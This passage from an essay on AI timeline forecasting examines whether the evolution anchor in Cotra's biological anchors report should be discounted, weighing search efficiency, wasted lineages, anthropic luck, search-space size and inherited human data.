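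The compact genome also helps. Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, very roughly estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. There are 4 to the power of three billion possible sequences of the human genome's length, so selection cannot have worked by trying genomes at random. It must have built on partial solutions, in a space where good genomes lie near other good ones. That structure may partly have evolved. *Selection for selectability*, an essay on inductive biases in evolution, considers genomes that make useful variation more likely. For example, a lineage whose mutations tend to lengthen both legs together will adapt faster than one whose mutations lengthen one leg at a time. One reader of the essay doubts that this is a major force. Shulman and Bostrom say one weakness of natural selection is that it fails to use similarities in the effects of different mutations,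 but they also report Baum's view that the genome's organisation gives evolutionary search a valuable representation. Nobody has quantified this effect, and it could offset a good part of the waste.

Finally, natural selection produces animals that learn, while most of the algorithms behind the measured ratios produce networks that do no further learning. In an experiment by Midler and Pan Vazquez, evolved starting weights cut the training a network needed about elevenfold, which hints at how much evolving a learner could help. One of the paper's reviewers liked the question but considered the computational setup incomplete and noted that the study made no comparison with biological data.

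Together, these points make it likely that natural selection was an inefficient way to get intelligence, mostly because it was doing many other things. They are much weaker evidence that it was a worse search method than a genetic algorithm on a computer.

### Parallel trials and serial steps

How much of the computation runs in parallel matters as well as the total amount. In the worked example with twelve-day lifespans, the 10⁴¹ FLOP cover 10³¹ lives, or about 10²¹ lives in each of 10¹⁰ generations. The lives within a generation are parallel trials, and only successive generations build on each other.

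An evolution strategy benefits from a larger population until the number of copies approaches the number of weight directions that matter. After that, extra copies only refine a gradient estimate that is already accurate enough. A genetic algorithm reaches diminishing returns much sooner. No genome has close to 10²¹ positions, so most of the 10²¹ lives in a generation would be redundant even if they all belonged to a single population.

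Almost none of the nematodes alive at any time were ancestors of humans, and a useful mutation in one species generally cannot spread to another. Suppose we count only the population in the direct line to humans, and assume it always had a million members, 100 times the usual estimate of the human effective population size. If every member had a brain as powerful as ours, the total over 10¹⁶ seconds would be 10³⁷ FLOP. The true figure would be far lower, because for most of that time the ancestors had tiny nervous systems.

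By this count, at least four orders of magnitude of the anchor went to other lineages. Some of that computation contributed to our evolution, since predators, prey and parasites helped shape our ancestors. When one species died out, another could also take its place, which is a form of selection between lineages. But an engineer would not need to simulate 10²¹ worms to reproduce these effects. This reason to lower the anchor does not depend on gradients, and Cotra's remark about population sizes also supports lowering it.

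The same distinction limits an objection that would raise the anchor, perhaps by a lot. Intelligent beings can only ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve where it has evolved, so our existence is weak evidence that it was easy. Shulman and Bostrom compare a world in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one in which only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. Intelligent beings in either world would find the same history behind them. Ege Erdil's *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* applies this to the anchor. If 10⁴¹ FLOP produced intelligence on only a tiny fraction of planets, one might have to divide by that fraction to find how much computation is reliably enough, and the fraction could be almost anything.

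John Schulman's reply, according to Ahuja and Schmidt, is that running N independent searches and picking the winner is much less useful than running one search N times as long. The luck of having N planets can only replace guesses that no search could have worked out step by step, so it is equivalent to much less than a factor of N in computation.

Erdil then estimated how much less, using a model by the economist Robin Hanson. Suppose intelligence requires n hard steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time T grows as Tⁿ, because doubling the time doubles the chance of each step. Erdil puts the chance on one planet at about 10⁻²⁰ in ten billion years. Raising it to roughly even odds means multiplying T by 10^(20/n).

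| Hard steps n | Extra time needed for about even odds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁰ times |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ times |
| 3 | about 5 million times |
| 6 | about 2,000 times |
| 10 | 100 times |

Ahuja and Schmidt cite Hanson's estimate of six steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12, and put the correction at up to six orders of magnitude. With six steps, luck would raise the anchor by about as much as an R of 2,000 would lower it.

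The evolution anchor may need no correction for luck. In Hanson's model, the hard steps in a successful history look evenly spaced, with gaps about as long as the time left before the planet becomes uninhabitable. For the Earth, that is hundreds of millions of years, so the few million years from apes to humans were too short for a hard step. If what matters for general intelligence happened in that period, luck did not play much part in it. But if the hard part was, say, the first flexible learning system in an early animal, this argument doesn't rule out a large role for luck.

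### Whether evolution's search had a gradient to follow

The largest values of R give the weakest case for carrying the gap over to general intelligence. Ratios in the thousands come from problems where every operation between the weights and the loss is differentiable. Natural selection changed DNA, which affects the number of offspring only through the growth of a body and years of behaviour in a world full of other animals, and no one can backpropagate through that. When engineers used evolution in a similar role, to search over architectures or learning rules, the competing methods mostly had to work from scores too, and R was close to 1. Even where a derivative exists, a long inner loop can make it useless.

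Jennifer Lin's *A review of the bio anchors report* (April 2022) raises a related problem that would push the anchor up. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise her review, rerunning evolution would take a complex environment, a space of possible brains at least as rich as the one evolution searched, and simulated bodies to connect the two. She thinks this space of brains is much larger than the space of 2020 algorithms, because signals in the brain run backwards as well as forwards, the rules that update its state seem more complicated, and its wiring changes during life. Researchers do not know how to specify such a space. She suggests defining one that includes animal brains, then estimating how much computation various search methods, including brute force, would need to find something as capable as a human brain.

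If she is right, the measured ratios leave out the hardest part of the problem. In the experiments, both methods tuned the same network, which someone had already confirmed could do the task. Gradient descent finds good weights efficiently within a given design, but it cannot show that the design has to change.

A reader who replied to Lin found the critique important but disagreed with it. He thinks it depends on the probability that the brain relies on a special architecture that today's methods lack and that imitating evolution would probably miss. He says Lin puts this probability at about 50% and Cotra at about 10%, while he considers 5% generous, given the progress of AI and what we know about the brain. He could find no argument that would settle the disagreement. Progress since 2022 supports the lower estimates. Alexander found in a 2026 review that the main trends in AI have stayed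 smooth and that no paradigm shift has overturned Cotra's framework.

#### Computation for living and computation for searching

Nearly all of the 10⁴¹ FLOP was computation that animals such as worms used to move, feed and avoid harm, and selection acted only on the outcome. Measuring a chatbot's training compute in the same way would mean adding up the computation behind every answer that the chatbot and all its predecessors ever gave.

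The total computation is the number of candidates multiplied by the computation for testing each one. An R in fitness evaluations changes only the number of candidates, but the computation per test can also shrink without gradients. Shulman and Bostrom think an adequate test of an artificial organism could plausibly take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a whole life. A worm spends much of its life on things that provide no new information about its genome.

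For a human-like learner, however, each test takes more computation. In the worked example, a worm's life takes 10¹⁰ FLOP, while a human upbringing to the age of 32 takes 10²⁴. If engineers searched for such a learner with 20,000 full trials, the number each method got in the large architecture search by Real and colleagues, they would need 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Nobody knows whether 20,000 trials would be anywhere near enough, and small versions might do for the early ones. A sensible estimate might multiply the computation for one learner by the number of learners to try, rather than start from 10⁴¹.

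Whether this is the better approach depends on how much of human ability comes from selection and how much from learning. In the discussion *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, including the brain's architecture and reward signals, and that this algorithm then acquired the abilities within each life. He contrasts this with the view of a school that includes the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who give learning during life a smaller role.

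Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, takes a position close to Byrnes's and gives some arithmetic. Even if a brain makes only two updates per second, a 20-year generation contains about 1.2 billion of them, while selection makes one update per generation. Pope also thinks that the brain's learning method is probably stronger than evolution, so that each of its updates accumulates more information. Culture then passes part of what one generation learns to the next. (The two updates per second are his conservative guess, and an update to a few synapses is hard to compare with a shift in the gene pool.)

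If this view is right, gradient descent should mainly be compared with the brain's own learning, and the ratios from digit images do not apply to that comparison. The 10⁴¹ total includes the updates that brains make during life, so dividing it by R treats those updates as if selection had made them. If genes instead specify much of the mind in detail, gradient descent has to rebuild from data what selection put in the genes. A large R would then be more relevant, though it would apply to a description of at most 750 megabytes.

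#### Knowledge that models inherit

A crude comparison suggests an enormous discount to the evolution anchor. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that, in Cotra's calculation, our average ancestral population did about as much computation every second as it took to train GPT-4, though the estimate they cite corresponds to two seconds. Taken literally, the anchor implies that GPT-4 should be about as capable as what evolution could produce in a couple of seconds. But GPT-4 could write essays and computer programs, which even worms, the product of far more evolution, cannot do.

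But GPT-4 learned from text written by people whose brains evolution had already built. This is Hobbhahn's second reason, and it is hard to separate from his first. The gap between 10⁴¹ and 2 × 10²⁵ combines the efficiency of gradient descent, the computation wasted on other species, the work of human engineers and the use of human-written text. The ratio of about five quadrillion is therefore almost no evidence about R. It does suggest that a developer who can use human data will need far less than 10⁴¹, and this reason to lower the anchor would remain even if R were exactly 1.

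Inherited data would help less with abilities that nobody has written down. A system that had to discover these in a simulated world would be in a position closer to natural selection's, and the compute needed for the simulation would then matter too. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated that running the hardware for the game Minecraft for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and hardware for simulating the atmosphere about 4 × 10²⁹. Both are negligible next to 10⁴¹, but either would be most of the total if added to the 1.5 × 10²⁷ in the last row of the discounted anchors. A discount for better search applies to the brains in the simulation, and it reduces the compute for the world around them only if the search also needs fewer simulation steps.

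### What a discount does to the forecast

Under Cotra's assumed trends in hardware prices and algorithms, each factor of ten in R brings the anchor forward by about four years. In Alexander's account, the effective computation behind the largest training runs (adjusted for better algorithms) has grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra's assumptions implied about 3.6-fold. The 10.7 includes growth in spending and longer training runs. At 10.7-fold a year, a factor of ten in R brings the anchor forward by about one year, and an R of 3,000 brings it forward by three or four.

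That rate cannot last long enough to reach the anchor. With an R of 3,000, the anchor is about 12 orders of magnitude above GPT-4. Even if spending only doubled every year, it would be about 4,000 times higher after twelve years. Once spending stops growing, each factor of ten again takes several years, and the choice of R matters more.

It mattered little for Cotra's median. Alexander finds that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result. He attributes the forecast's error mainly to algorithmic progress, which he puts at 200% a year and Cotra put at 30%. She had relied mostly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for a transformative AI. R could make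 a difference at the late end of the forecast, because a quarter of Cotra's probability lay after about 2085, where an anchor of 10⁴¹ puts its weight.

Holden Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends the method as a way to set limits. For that purpose, 10⁴¹ needs to be very probably enough, and a discount makes the limit tighter but less safe. Someone who uses the anchor this way has reason to leave R near 1 and to worry more about Lin's search space and the luck of the Earth, which could make even 10⁴¹ too low. Someone who wants a central estimate has to pick values for R, the wasted lineages and the inherited knowledge, and each of the last two could matter as much as R.
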